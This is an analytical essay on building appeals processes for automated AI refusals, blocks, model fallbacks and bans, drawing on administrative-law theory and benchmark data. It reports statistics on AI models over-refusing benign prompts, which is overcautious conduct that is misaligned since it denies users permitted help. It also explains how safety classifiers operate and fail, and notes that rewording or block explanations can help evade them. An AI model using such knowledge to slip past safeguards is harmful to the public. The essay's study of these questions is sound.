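# Designing appeals for automated AI refusals at scale

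## Automated refusals and the ways to object to them today

AI services such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse some requests. Software decides within seconds, without a person reviewing the request first. Any automated decision not to serve a request as the user asked counts as a refusal. The model may decline to help, a separate safety system may block the request, or the service may pass it to a weaker model. The companies do this largely to keep people from using powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harm. Both acknowledge that their systems also refuse harmless requests.

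An appeal is a request to reconsider one decision, and it must receive an answer. Benefits agencies and health insurers have run appeals for decades, so AI companies can learn from their experience, including what goes wrong. To offer appeals, an AI company would have to settle who can file, who or what decides the case, how much the process may cost, and whether to use the results to improve the system that made the mistake. For most refusals, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently promises an appeal in this sense, though both offer other ways to object.

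### Four decisions a user may want to contest

The most familiar refusals are those the model writes itself. Developers train it to decline certain requests, and the refusal appears as ordinary text in the conversation.

A block happens when a safety classifier, a smaller AI system separate from the main model, flags a request or output. The main model then either never answers or stops partway through. A fallback starts with the same kind of flag, but the service then reruns the request on a less capable model and returns that model's answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that a fallback is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That seems right, although the user still does not get the model they chose.

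An account ban differs from all of these because it blocks a person's access to the service rather than a single request. Bans are relevant here because repeated flags can lead to them, and because most of the companies' formal processes for objections are for bans.

Users cannot always tell a block from a refusal that the model wrote. When developers send requests from their own software through an API, both outcomes can return the same status, "refusal". Anthropic tells developers to check a separate category field to learn which classifier blocked a request. OpenAI similarly distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from model-level refusals, where the model responds but declines to help.

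### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a nursing student asks Claude Fable 5 how botulinum toxin stops a muscle from contracting. The answer is textbook material, but it also falls under toxicology, which Anthropic treats as dual-use, meaning that people can use the same knowledge for medicine or for an attack.

The first step is a check by classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every user request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. A lecture handout the student attached could therefore set off a block even if the typed question would not.

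If a classifier flags the question, the Claude app by default runs it again on another model, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology. The student sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. Opus 5 is the weaker model, but its answer to this question may well be just as good. The conversation then stays on Opus 5 unless the student switches back, which may cause another fallback because the original question is still in the conversation.

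A developer who sends the same question through the API has a harder time. The reply can be empty except for the category "bio" and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Another model will try the question only if the developer has set that up. Anthropic charges for empty replies in this category.

Opus 5 has its own safeguards. If they also block the question, Anthropic advises editing the message and trying again. Even if no classifier flags the question, Fable itself may refuse to answer, though that is unlikely for a question this plain.

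People would not normally lose an account over one toxicology question, but a long run of them might start to matter, because account history can affect how the companies treat later requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company is building into its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its Astra model, says the company refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity help to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. When it introduced its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also warned that a high volume of biology requests that looked risky to its systems could lead to temporary extra checks on everything the account sent to two of those models, whatever the topic. A student facing those checks would have a complaint about how the account is treated, which is separate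 from a complaint about any one refusal.

Refusals are hardest to undo inside other companies' products. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI may block an identifier when it is highly confident of a violation involving biology or chemistry. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier." If the student was using a study app and OpenAI blocked their identifier by mistake, even a successful complaint would not restore it.

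### How a classifier that rarely errs can be wrong in most of its blocks

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. People often confuse the classifier's error rate with its precision, and the difference is important for appeals.

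A hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false positives) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The classifier classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, but only 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. An objection to a randomly chosen block would therefore be justified about nine times in ten.

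The cause is the base rate. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, so a small percentage of the harmless pile is still much larger than nearly all of the harmful pile. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

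With the same classifier, the share of blocks that are correct rises to about 49% if one request in a hundred is harmful, and to 91% if one in ten is. Better engineering also helps, but slowly. Cutting wrongful flags tenfold, to 0.1% of harmless requests, would still leave about half of the blocks in the original example wrong.

Anthropic charges for blocked requests in biology and a few other categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose those categories because its false-positive rates were lowest there as of September 2026. That may be a fair way to choose, but even with a low false-positive rate, most of the people charged for an empty reply could be harmless. Whether they are depends on how common harmful requests are in those categories, and Anthropic gives no figures with its explanation.

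The best-known figure from the Fable 5 launch needs similar care. Anthropic reported, from early data, that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback at all. A session can contain many requests, so this is not the share of requests that fell back. Nor is it an error rate, since it lumps together the attacker whom the classifier caught and the student whom it inconvenienced. It is also an average over everyone. At launch Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a working biologist would have met fallbacks constantly while most programmers barely noticed them. (An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).)

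Whether that launch policy caused mistakes depends on which rule it is judged against. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the provider's own rules, correctly applied to the true facts, would allow. If the rule was "send most biology to the weaker model", the classifier applied it correctly to the nursing student, and there was no false refusal. If the rule was the company's general policy against misuse, the student did nothing wrong and the fallback was an error. Anthropic tends to use "false positive" in the second, looser sense. For instance, it reports that the cybersecurity safeguards introduced with Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives than before, which it attributes partly to now letting users find software vulnerabilities with the model. So some of the improvement came from changing the rule. I expect a reviewer with no guidance on which rule to apply would decide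 identical appeals differently, and an appeal is in any case a poor way to fix a rule that is too broad.

### What 7,664 test prompts showed

Outsiders cannot see how many real refusals come from classifiers and how many from models, but they can send the same prompts to several services and count each kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) did this in August 2026 with 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites. The suites' makers had labelled 5,914 of the prompts benign, 1,149 controversial and 601 harmful. Many of the benign prompts were written to sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too readily. Jordan sent each prompt once to each of six models, with no earlier conversation. Jordan counted a written refusal only when two AI judges from other companies both labelled the reply as one, and identified blocks from the technical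 data returned with each response.

Claude Opus 5's refusals were split almost evenly between the two sources, with 794 blocks by the classifier and 790 refusals written by the model. Written refusals far outnumbered blocks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,029 to 146), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (1,344 to 38) and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (1,990, with no input blocks). An appeals process that covered only classifier blocks would have reached about half of the refusals on Opus 5 and one in eight on GPT-5.6 Sol.

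Of the 794 blocks on Opus 5, 517 (65%) were on prompts labelled benign. The data cannot show what share of blocks are wrong, because the mix of prompts is artificial and precision depends heavily on the mix, as the invented service showed. The labels also come from the people who built the suites, who were not applying Anthropic's rules.

False-refusal rates varied widely between suites. Counting both blocks and written refusals, Opus 5 refused 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest, an older suite, and 1.0% of those in OKTest. On two suites with harder borderline prompts, it refused 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard and 28.7% of FalseReject. Haiku 4.5's rates ranged from under 1% to 45%. A company could truthfully advertise either end of the range, but neither figure would measure how often people like the nursing student are wrongly refused. The source of the refusals also varied. The classifier produced nearly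 three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, while the model wrote slightly more than half of those on FalseReject.

Jordan also found that software has trouble recognising written refusals. A common method is to look for stock opening phrases, such as an apology. On GPT-5 mini, an older OpenAI model, this method counted 32.8% of replies as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often opens with such a phrase and then answers. On Opus 5, it counted 7.0% and the judges counted 11.5%. A company could attach an appeal button to a block, which leaves a machine-readable record, but a button triggered by opening phrases would miss some written refusals and appear under some helpful answers.

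### What a user can do now

The quickest remedy is to edit the request and try again. Anthropic says editing often helps after a fallback. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary procedural detail, but warns that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

Sometimes even the original wording gets an answer on another try. Jordan sent each refused prompt outside the harmful set four more times, and Opus 5 gave a mixture of answers and written refusals on about 10% of those with enough clear verdicts. The figure was 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are rough because they depend heavily on how one treats replies on which the judges disagreed. They also cover only refusals that the model wrote, so they don't show whether a classifier would change its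 output on a second try.

Retrying takes little effort, and it may be all a student needs if she just wants an answer. But it leaves the work of correcting the mistake to the person wrongly refused, and it can backfire. According to OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6, new activity that its systems considered risky could extend the extra checks on an account, so someone who kept rephrasing a wrongly flagged question might have prolonged those checks.

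Users can also send a feedback report. Claude has a "Send feedback" function and ChatGPT has a thumbs-down control. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a feedback command in Codex, its coding tool, for requests that the system has wrongly rerouted. Anthropic and OpenAI say the reports help improve their systems, but neither promises to reply or to review the request. OpenAI said a thumbs-down does not immediately lift account-level checks.

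OpenAI's support desk comes closest to an appeal against a refusal. The company invites people to write in if a "clearly benign or authorized request" keeps getting blocked, and asks for the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task, which is much of what a reviewer would need. But OpenAI does not say that anyone will reconsider the block, and a single wrong refusal does not seem to qualify. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* has a section headed "Appeals" for API customers whose access the company has limited over suspicious cybersecurity activity. The section contains only a one-sentence instruction to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Anthropic's developer documentation directs people to support in one narrow case, when Anthropic's systems keep declining a reworded request because it seems to ask for the model's internal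 reasoning.

Both companies also offer verified access, with looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked in advance. Anthropic has programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI has Daybreak for cybersecurity and a biology programme for vetted organisations. These programmes help with future requests but would do little for a nursing student with one question. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one researcher complained that the block notice kept pointing to a programme that seemed unavailable to individuals.

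Users can, however, appeal bans. Anthropic gives banned users an appeal form and says it will reply, and it lets members of a paused organisation request a review. OpenAI says its team will review appeals against bans and respond. It makes the same promise about warnings in *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, while Anthropic takes objections to warnings by email.

| Route | What the user is contesting | Does the company promise an answer on the case? |
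|---|---|---|
| Edit and retry | One refusal | No, the system just runs again |
| Feedback report | One refusal | No |
| Contacting support | Repeated blocks or limited access | It invites contact but does not promise a review |
| Verified access | Nothing past; it covers future requests | It decides on the applicant, not on the refusal |
| Appeal against a warning or ban | A decision about the account | Yes |

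If reviewers' time is scarce, using it on bans is reasonable, because a ban can take away someone's work and tools, while a fallback usually just gives them a slightly worse answer. The argument is weaker for people whose whole field falls within a classifier's range. A virologist who gets a fallback on most questions has lost much of what a ban would take away, but because it happened one request at a time, no one has promised to answer her objections.

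OpenAI promises to respond to appeals "as promptly as possible" and Anthropic as soon as it can, though Anthropic notes that replies are currently slower than normal. Neither sets a deadline or commits to giving reasons. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had shut down accounts. A reply acknowledged that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

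## What an appeal is for: Mashaw's three models

A reviewer who receives an objection to a refusal could check whether the system applied the company's rules correctly, ask what the user needs and look for a safe way to provide it, or give the user a fair chance to argue their claim. If a company opens an appeal form without choosing among these jobs, its reviewers will probably do all three and so decide similar cases differently.

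Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, separated these jobs in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of how the US Social Security Administration decides who is too disabled to work. State agencies made the first decision, mostly from medical evidence. A claimant who lost could ask the agency to reconsider, then have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then go to federal court. Administrative law judges work for the Administration but decide independently. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw 1980) put the 1978 caseload at 1.3 million and the average cost of deciding a claim at less than $500.

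### Three ideas of a good decision

Critics of the disability programme disagreed about what it was for, and Mashaw found three positions in their arguments. Halliday and Scott, in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, explain that he used "administrative justice" to mean the qualities of an agency's decision process that give people reason to accept the outcome. Each of his models gives a different reason for accepting a decision.

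Under bureaucratic rationality, lawmakers have decided who deserves support, and the agency has to carry out their policy accurately and cheaply. Junior officers decide cases by following detailed rules. Personal discretion is a defect here, because two officers might use it differently. A decision is good if the officer applied the rules to a true account of the claimant's circumstances.

The professional treatment model is based on medicine. A professional combines other people's reports with their own observations and reaches conclusions that Mashaw called "as much art as science". The aim is to meet the client's needs, and the professional can revise a judgment whenever a treatment fails or the client's condition changes.

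Mashaw's moral judgment model comes from the courts, where the decision-maker must establish the facts and also judge what is reasonable and what a person deserves. The decision-maker therefore owes each side a full and equal chance to present its case and rebut what others say against it.

Mashaw focused on initial decisions. Michael Adler, a British scholar of social policy, later matched each model with a form of redress, shown in the last row of the table below.

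| | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Carry out a settled policy accurately and cheaply | Meet the client's needs | Settle a contested claim fairly |
| Who decides | Officers following rules | A trained professional | A neutral adjudicator |
| A good decision | Applies the rules to the true facts | Fits this person, and changes as their needs change | Comes after a full chance to be heard |
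| What an appeal does | Reviews the file inside the agency | Provides a second opinion, or a complaint to a professional body | Takes the dispute to a court or tribunal |

Mashaw found all three models attractive but thought that they competed and that the logic of any one tends to "drive the characteristics of the others from the field". An agency may show traces of each, though one usually dominates.

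Automated refusals look like an extreme form of bureaucratic rationality, with no officer at all. But an officer can point to the rule and the fact that decided a claim, whereas a classifier produces a score based on what it learned from examples. A reviewer checking whether the system followed the rule must first work out which rule the score stood in for.

### Adler's additions, and whether they belong

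In 2003 Adler added three models to reflect newer ways of running public services. Under managerialism, managers are free to run their departments but must meet published performance standards, so the remedy for poor service is publicity. Under consumerism, the agency tries to satisfy its users, who can complain or get compensation. Under the market model, a dissatisfied customer can leave or sue.

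AI users will recognise these remedies. When Anthropic publishes the share of sessions without a fallback, outsiders can use that managerial figure to judge the company. A thumbs-down is a consumer complaint, and a refund for an empty reply would be compensation. Leaving is a good remedy when a competitor will answer the same question, but it helps a virologist much less if the leading companies all restrict virology.

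Critics reply that most of Adler's additions to Mashaw's models have little to do with how an official should decide a case. *Thinking about Administrative Justice* (2019), a post on legal scholar Paul Daly's blog Administrative Law Matters, borrows a distinction between making the right decision, correcting a wrong one, and fixing the system so that the error doesn't recur. Daly accepts Mashaw's models as a guide to first decisions but places most of Adler's additions in the other two categories, redress and management.

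Arvind, Halliday and Stirton (2024), in *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems*, partly agree. Looking only at first decisions, they find just one new model in Adler's list, in which the official asks what the claimant wants. But they defend his wider aim of describing whole systems, including redress. They also point out that a system's designers may find its decisions acceptable for reasons its users don't share. This wider view is more useful for designing appeals, because an appeal is a form of redress and is mostly used by people dissatisfied with the first decision.

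Mashaw's list also has gaps. Halliday and Scott observe that he drew it from arguments about one American programme at one time, so there was little reason to expect it to be complete. They compare it with the political scientist Robert Kagan's classification of decision systems as hierarchical or participatory, and as legally formal or informal. Mashaw's models cover three of the four combinations, leaving out negotiation, which is participatory and informal. For a refused request, negotiation would mean the user and a reviewer working out a narrower version that the company is willing to answer. At present, users mostly have to guess at that version by rewording their requests.

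Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien raise a more basic objection in *Reimagining Administrative Justice* (2019). They complain that the models assume an individual case "landing on the desk of a decision-maker" and leave out equality and shared interests. Daly answers in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* (2019) that Mashaw was interpreting the disability system as he found it, and that nothing in his models stops an official from investigating more widely. Daly is probably right about the models, but the complaint applies to many appeal systems, which seldom lead anyone to question a rule that is too broad.

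### Why Mashaw put management ahead of hearings

Mashaw's doubts about appeals go back to his 1974 article "The Management Side of Due Process". Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In 1970, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that welfare recipients must get a hearing before an agency cuts off their benefits, and many lawyers hoped that more hearings would make agencies more accurate.

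*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts Mashaw's argument that hearings work only for someone who is assertive, understands the programme and can gather evidence and present it well. Few benefits claimants were like that. Mashaw proposed that agencies set concrete standards for accuracy, fairness and speed, check samples of their decisions continually, and respond to recurring mistakes with training or extra staff. This would make the agency, rather than the claimant, responsible for finding errors.

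In the 1980 article, Mashaw also made an economic argument that the dollar value of a claim is too simple a measure of what preventing a wrong decision is worth. A disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average, so by that measure preventing one wrong decision in every hundred claims would be worth $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on each decision. But the money from a wrongly denied claim stays with taxpayers, so society loses only the extra good it would have done the claimant. That loss is large for someone with a severe disability and small for someone very close to the legal line. Since most claims that reached a hearing were close ones, he reasoned, officials could defend either outcome, and the main function of the hearing was to make the result legitimate.

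This reasoning assumes that appeals are close cases in which a mistake either way does limited damage. That fits disability, which is a continuum, so a borderline claimant has a middling case. With a borderline AI request, the reviewer is often unsure whether answering would be harmless or very dangerous, and either mistake may be serious. The same question about a toxin might come from a student or from someone planning a poisoning. Many refusals also aren't close. The nursing student's textbook question about botulinum toxin would be an easy appeal, and Mashaw thought correcting obvious mistakes was worth paying for.

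Mashaw's other warnings apply better to AI refusals. Delay does the most harm to people with the strongest claims, because they should have had the benefit from the start. Consistency also has a drawback. A fixed grid of age, education and work history would make disability decisions uniform, but one person's claim might succeed and another's fail because the first was 45 and the second 44. A company that forbids its reviewers to consider context would get the same kind of consistency, with the same drawback.

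In 1983 Mashaw wrote that lawyers who concentrated on hearings and courts had a "sure instinct for the capillary", since the great majority of claims never reached either. Greenberg (1984), in *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, called Mashaw's book "a dangerous work". Greenberg was an administrative law judge, so he had a stake, but he made two good points. First, appeals were no longer marginal, since requests for hearings rose almost 14% in the 1982 fiscal year while initial claims fell almost 22%. Second, if the agency published its appeal decisions as precedent, a single appeal could influence thousands of claims that no judge would ever see.

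AI companies could make more use of Greenberg's second point than the Social Security Administration could. A company can change a threshold or retrain a classifier once and affect every later request, whereas an agency that changes its interpretation has to retrain thousands of people. Whether a company should train on appeals is a harder question.

Management can fail as well. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, examined a quality review programme for veterans' appeals and found that the cases selected for review fared no better than the rest. Managers had used the programme to appear accurate to outside overseers, and a company could easily use a dashboard the same way.

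Other writers tried to keep individual review while asking less of the claimant. Judge Henry Friendly suggested in 1975 that for "mass justice" a neutral official should gather the facts, so that the claimant would not have to act like a lawyer. Marcus and colleagues want courts to combine Friendly's idea with Mashaw's. They draw on *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court did not give a father jailed over unpaid child support a right to a lawyer, but required substitute safeguards, such as finding out whether he could afford to pay. An appeal form for refusals could work the same way. The company already has the request and the classifier's result, so the form could ask only for the one or two facts the reviewer lacks.

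### What only the affected person can tell the company

A company that samples its own blocks can find many mistakes without hearing from anyone, but it can't find them all, because some depend on facts that only the user knows. A reviewer who reads only the conversation may have no way to know that the user is a pharmacist, that the "target" in a hacking request is the user's own server, or that an alarming passage comes from a novel.

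Users rarely know how the company treated other people, so they can't tell a one-off error from a pattern. And no one appeals when a classifier lets a harmful request through, so a company that learned about its safeguards only from appeals would often hear that they were too strict and almost never that they were too lax.

Danielle Citron argued for the individual's side in *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article about government software. She described benefits systems whose programmers had mistranslated policy into code, so that every claimant was subject to rules no legislature had passed. Citron wanted agencies to record the rules behind each automated decision and to give people notice they could use to challenge it. Without that, a claimant may know the result is wrong but be unable to identify the error. A developer can learn a little from the category "bio" on an empty reply,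 but a user can't rebut it without knowing which part of the request caused the refusal.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI systems make about them. European data protection law already provides such a right for some fully automated decisions, and Kaminski and Urban compared ways of designing one, from detailed procedures to broad standards. Part of the case for such a right concerns respect rather than accuracy. A company that accuses someone of preparing a cyberattack treats them with more respect if it explains the accusation and considers their answer than if it silently corrects its statistics. That argument is strong for accusations and bans, but fairly weak for a fallback on a homework question, where the company has accused nobody.

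There has already been a similar argument about social media. Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that critics and lawmakers pay too much attention to decisions on individual posts. In Douek's view, platforms make the more important choices earlier, when they design products, set thresholds and decide which kinds of error to tolerate, and outsiders learn little about those choices by reviewing posts one at a time. Douek proposed measures aimed at the organisation, such as separating the people who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, and requiring companies to publish plans and report whether they followed them. Kate Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that Douek was attacking a caricature, because scholars had been studying moderation as a system for years.

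Klonick's reply is about which views people held, and it doesn't rebut most of Douek's proposals. A more practical answer is that companies can both handle individual complaints and review their systems as a whole. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle users' complaints, and the largest ones must also assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

Douek's argument also needs adjusting for AI refusals. When a platform removes a public post, the post's readers may notice, and researchers can sometimes measure the pattern of removals. Only the user and the company see a refusal in a private conversation, and test prompts like Jordan's can't substitute for real conversations. Complaints from real users are therefore scarcer and more valuable evidence than complaints about posts. They still can't replace the company's own checks, because complaints don't show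 how many refusals were correct.

### A test for how much procedure is enough

American courts have a standard method for deciding how much process a person should get. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received payments since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and then wrote that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to add evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence, but the agency stopped his benefits.

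He could still have asked for reconsideration and then a full hearing, with back payments if he won. Instead he sued, claiming that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped, as it did for welfare recipients after *Goldberg*. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that existing procedures will produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it;
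- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the private interest, the Court thought Eldridge's need was likely to be less than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty. On the risk of error, it reasoned that disability decisions usually rest on medical reports, which people can assess on paper, so an earlier hearing would add little. It also warned against reading too much into reversal statistics. Finally, it thought the cost of holding hearings on demand before every termination would outweigh the benefit.

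Due process binds governments, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't owe their users this analysis. *Mathews* is useful to them only as a way of thinking, although *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues for limits on how far contracts can push people into automated adjudication. For a company, the third factor would also have to include the public's interest in preventing misuse.

The Court didn't reduce its test to a formula, but a rough one helps in comparing cases. Let *p* be the chance that an extra step corrects a wrong refusal, *L* the user's loss if it stays wrong, and *c* the cost of the step. Let *q* be the chance that the step mistakenly gives a dangerous user what they want, and *H* the harm that would follow. The step is worth adding if:

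*pL* > *c* + *qH*

The amounts below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Case and extra step | Expected benefit to the user (*pL*) | Cost (*c*) | Expected harm (*qH*) | Worth adding? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Homework question, human review | 0.5 × $2 = $1 | $5 | About $0 | No |
| Homework question, second automated check | 0.3 × $2 = $0.60 | $0.01 | About $0 | Yes |
| Clinician, human review of the text | 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 | $50 | 1 in 10,000 × $10 million = $1,000 | No |
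| Clinician, human review with a credential check | 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 | $70 | 1 in 100,000 × $10 million = $100 | Yes |
| Banned account, human review with a chance to reply | 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 | $100 | 1 in 1,000 × $100,000 = $100 | Yes |

For the homework question, the student loses a few minutes and can often get an adequate answer from the weaker model. That loss is too small to justify a person's time, but it would probably justify an inexpensive automated recheck. Speed is important because winning the appeal after the assignment is due doesn't help the student, who gets nothing like Eldridge's back payments.

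The clinician loses much more, because the same classifier will keep blocking her. A successful appeal that covered her next 200 questions would be worth 200 times as much as one that covered a single question. Her case also depends on a fact that documents can prove, much as medical reports could settle Eldridge's, so a written procedure should be enough. But a reviewer who looks only at the text may release dangerous information to an impostor, and with these numbers that risk outweighs everything she gains. Her appeal is therefore worth hearing only if the reviewer checks her credentials.

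A ban may cost a developer their income, and the company may have inferred bad intent from a pattern of requests. Intent is harder to judge from a file than a diagnosis is, which strengthens the case for telling the user what the company thinks they did and letting them answer. Eldridge raised the remaining question of whether this should happen before or after the ban. If the company suspects an attack in progress, it has good reason to suspend the account first, but it then owes the user a fast review. An ambiguous pattern over several months doesn't justify suspending first, so a warning with reasons and time to respond would be fairer.

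The table shows the weakness of the test. Nobody knows *q* or *H* with much precision, and a company that assumes a large enough harm can justify refusing every appeal. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), Mashaw made a different criticism, that the Court emphasised technique over the values that due process is supposed to protect. A person's interest in getting an honest explanation, for example, has no obvious place in the formula. It could be counted as part of *L*, but someone would then have to give it a numerical value.

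### One refusal, three different appeals

Suppose a hospital doctor has a patient who may have botulism, a paralysing illness often caused by contaminated food. She asks Claude Fable how much toxin would explain his symptoms and how quickly they should appear. A biology classifier blocks the question, the fallback model's safeguards block it too, and she appeals.

Under bureaucratic rationality, the reviewer would compare the doctor's question with a written rule on toxins. Unless the rule mentioned her profession, anyone who asked the same question would get the same result. Another AI model could do most of this work within seconds, with people checking a sample of its decisions. The reviewer would reverse the block and record a classifier error if the rule permitted the question, and would otherwise uphold the block, however good the doctor's reasons for asking.

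Under the professional model, an appeal would go to someone who understands toxicology, who would want to know about the patient and might ask the doctor a question. They could decide that she needs the timing of symptoms but not the dose, or that a poison centre would serve her better than any AI model. A new test result could change the decision an hour later. Since the relationship matters as much as the single question, the natural next step would be to give her verified access, so that she doesn't have to appeal again for her next question.

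The moral judgment model would require the most procedure. The company would tell the doctor which part of her question caused the block and why it considers that part dangerous. She could respond, and someone independent of the team that built the classifier would weigh her patient's interest against the public's and give written reasons. A published decision could guide later cases about clinical emergencies.

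A company can't resolve the conflicts between these designs by offering all three. A reviewer who answers the doctor because she is a doctor no longer treats identical requests equally. Explaining exactly what caused the block respects her right to reply, but an attacker can use the same explanation to learn what to leave out next time. The independent hearing may produce the best-reasoned decision, but it will almost certainly come too late for the patient.

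Speed should determine which process this doctor gets first. The company could send her appeal to a specialist at once, have another reviewer check the rule afterwards, and hold a full hearing only if it threatens to close her account. This order would complicate its record-keeping, though. If the specialist tells her the timing of symptoms but withholds the dose, she may have everything she needs. The original block would still stand, so a company that counts only reversals would record her appeal as lost.

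## Who appeals and who does not

Most people who receive an adverse decision never contest it, and those who do are not a random sample. Economists explain the choice with a simple filing rule. A person appeals when

*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the person's own estimate of the chance of winning, *V* is what winning would be worth to them, and *c* is the burden of filing, including time, worry and money. *V* counts only what the appeal adds, so it is small if the person can easily get the same thing another way.

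Under this rule, a disabled person who stands to lose years of benefit payments might appeal even with a one-in-ten chance of winning. The nursing student with the botulinum question is almost certain to win, but she may not spend ten minutes on a form to get a homework answer. So whether people appeal depends on how much they have to gain as well as on whether anyone has wronged them.

### Appeals as a way of finding errors

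*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why courts have appeals. A legal system could reduce mistakes by spending more on every trial. Appeals can be cheaper if the losing side has some idea whether the court got it wrong, because the higher court then hears only a small set of cases in which mistakes are common. For the same reason, it makes sense to let the losing side, rather than the higher court, choose which cases are appealed.

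Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gave the condition under which only people with wrong decisions will appeal. Let *W* be the expected return from appealing a wrong decision, *N* the expected return from appealing a correct one, and *c* the cost of appealing. The condition is *W* > *c* > *N*. If *N* also exceeds *c*, every loser will appeal. The court can then add a fee *f* so that *W* > *c* + *f* > *N*. If *c* exceeds even *W*, nobody will appeal, but a subsidy can make it worthwhile for those with wrong decisions.

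Suppose a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 10% of correct ones, and every user values an answer at $100. An appeal is then worth $80 to a wrongly refused user and $10 to a correctly refused one. If filing takes $30 worth of effort, only wrongly refused users will appeal. If it takes $5 worth, everyone will, but adding a $20 fee would deter the correctly refused users without deterring the wrongly refused ones.

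The scheme works only if people can tell whether the first decision was wrong and value winning about equally. A rightly refused user who values the answer at $1,000 expects $100 from an appeal, which is more than the wrongly refused user's $80, so any fee that deters the first user also deters the second. Shavell's article has sections on both problems. They are probably worse for refusals than for lawsuits, since users seldom know which rule a classifier is meant to enforce, and an answer may be worth a few cents to one person and a fortune to another.

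Even in courts, appeals are far from perfect at separating wrong decisions from correct ones. Shavell (2009) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three quarters of appeals in the United States fail. One reason he gives for excessive appeals is that appellants don't pay the court's costs or the other side's. Losing parties may still have some idea of whether the decision was wrong, despite the high failure rate. If trial courts erred in 5% of cases and 25% of appeals succeeded, errors would be five times as common among appealed cases as among all cases.

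Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued that if only people with good cases appealed, a rational judge would notice and reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. People with bad cases would then appeal too, so appeals would no longer separate good cases from bad. Shavell answered that procedural rules should forbid judges to treat the mere fact of an appeal as evidence, and the teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that doing so would look unseemly. Schwartz thought this inadequate because the judge would still have every reason to infer from an appeal that the decision was wrong.

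Shavell's answer seems good enough for human judges, who follow many rules about what they may consider, but it is less reassuring for an AI reviewer. If a company trained a reviewer on past appeals and most of those had succeeded, the reviewer could learn to lean towards reversal in general, without anyone intending it.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Shavell looked at one person's choice. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes two sides would leave for a judge when they can settle out of court. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model and review how well it has held up.

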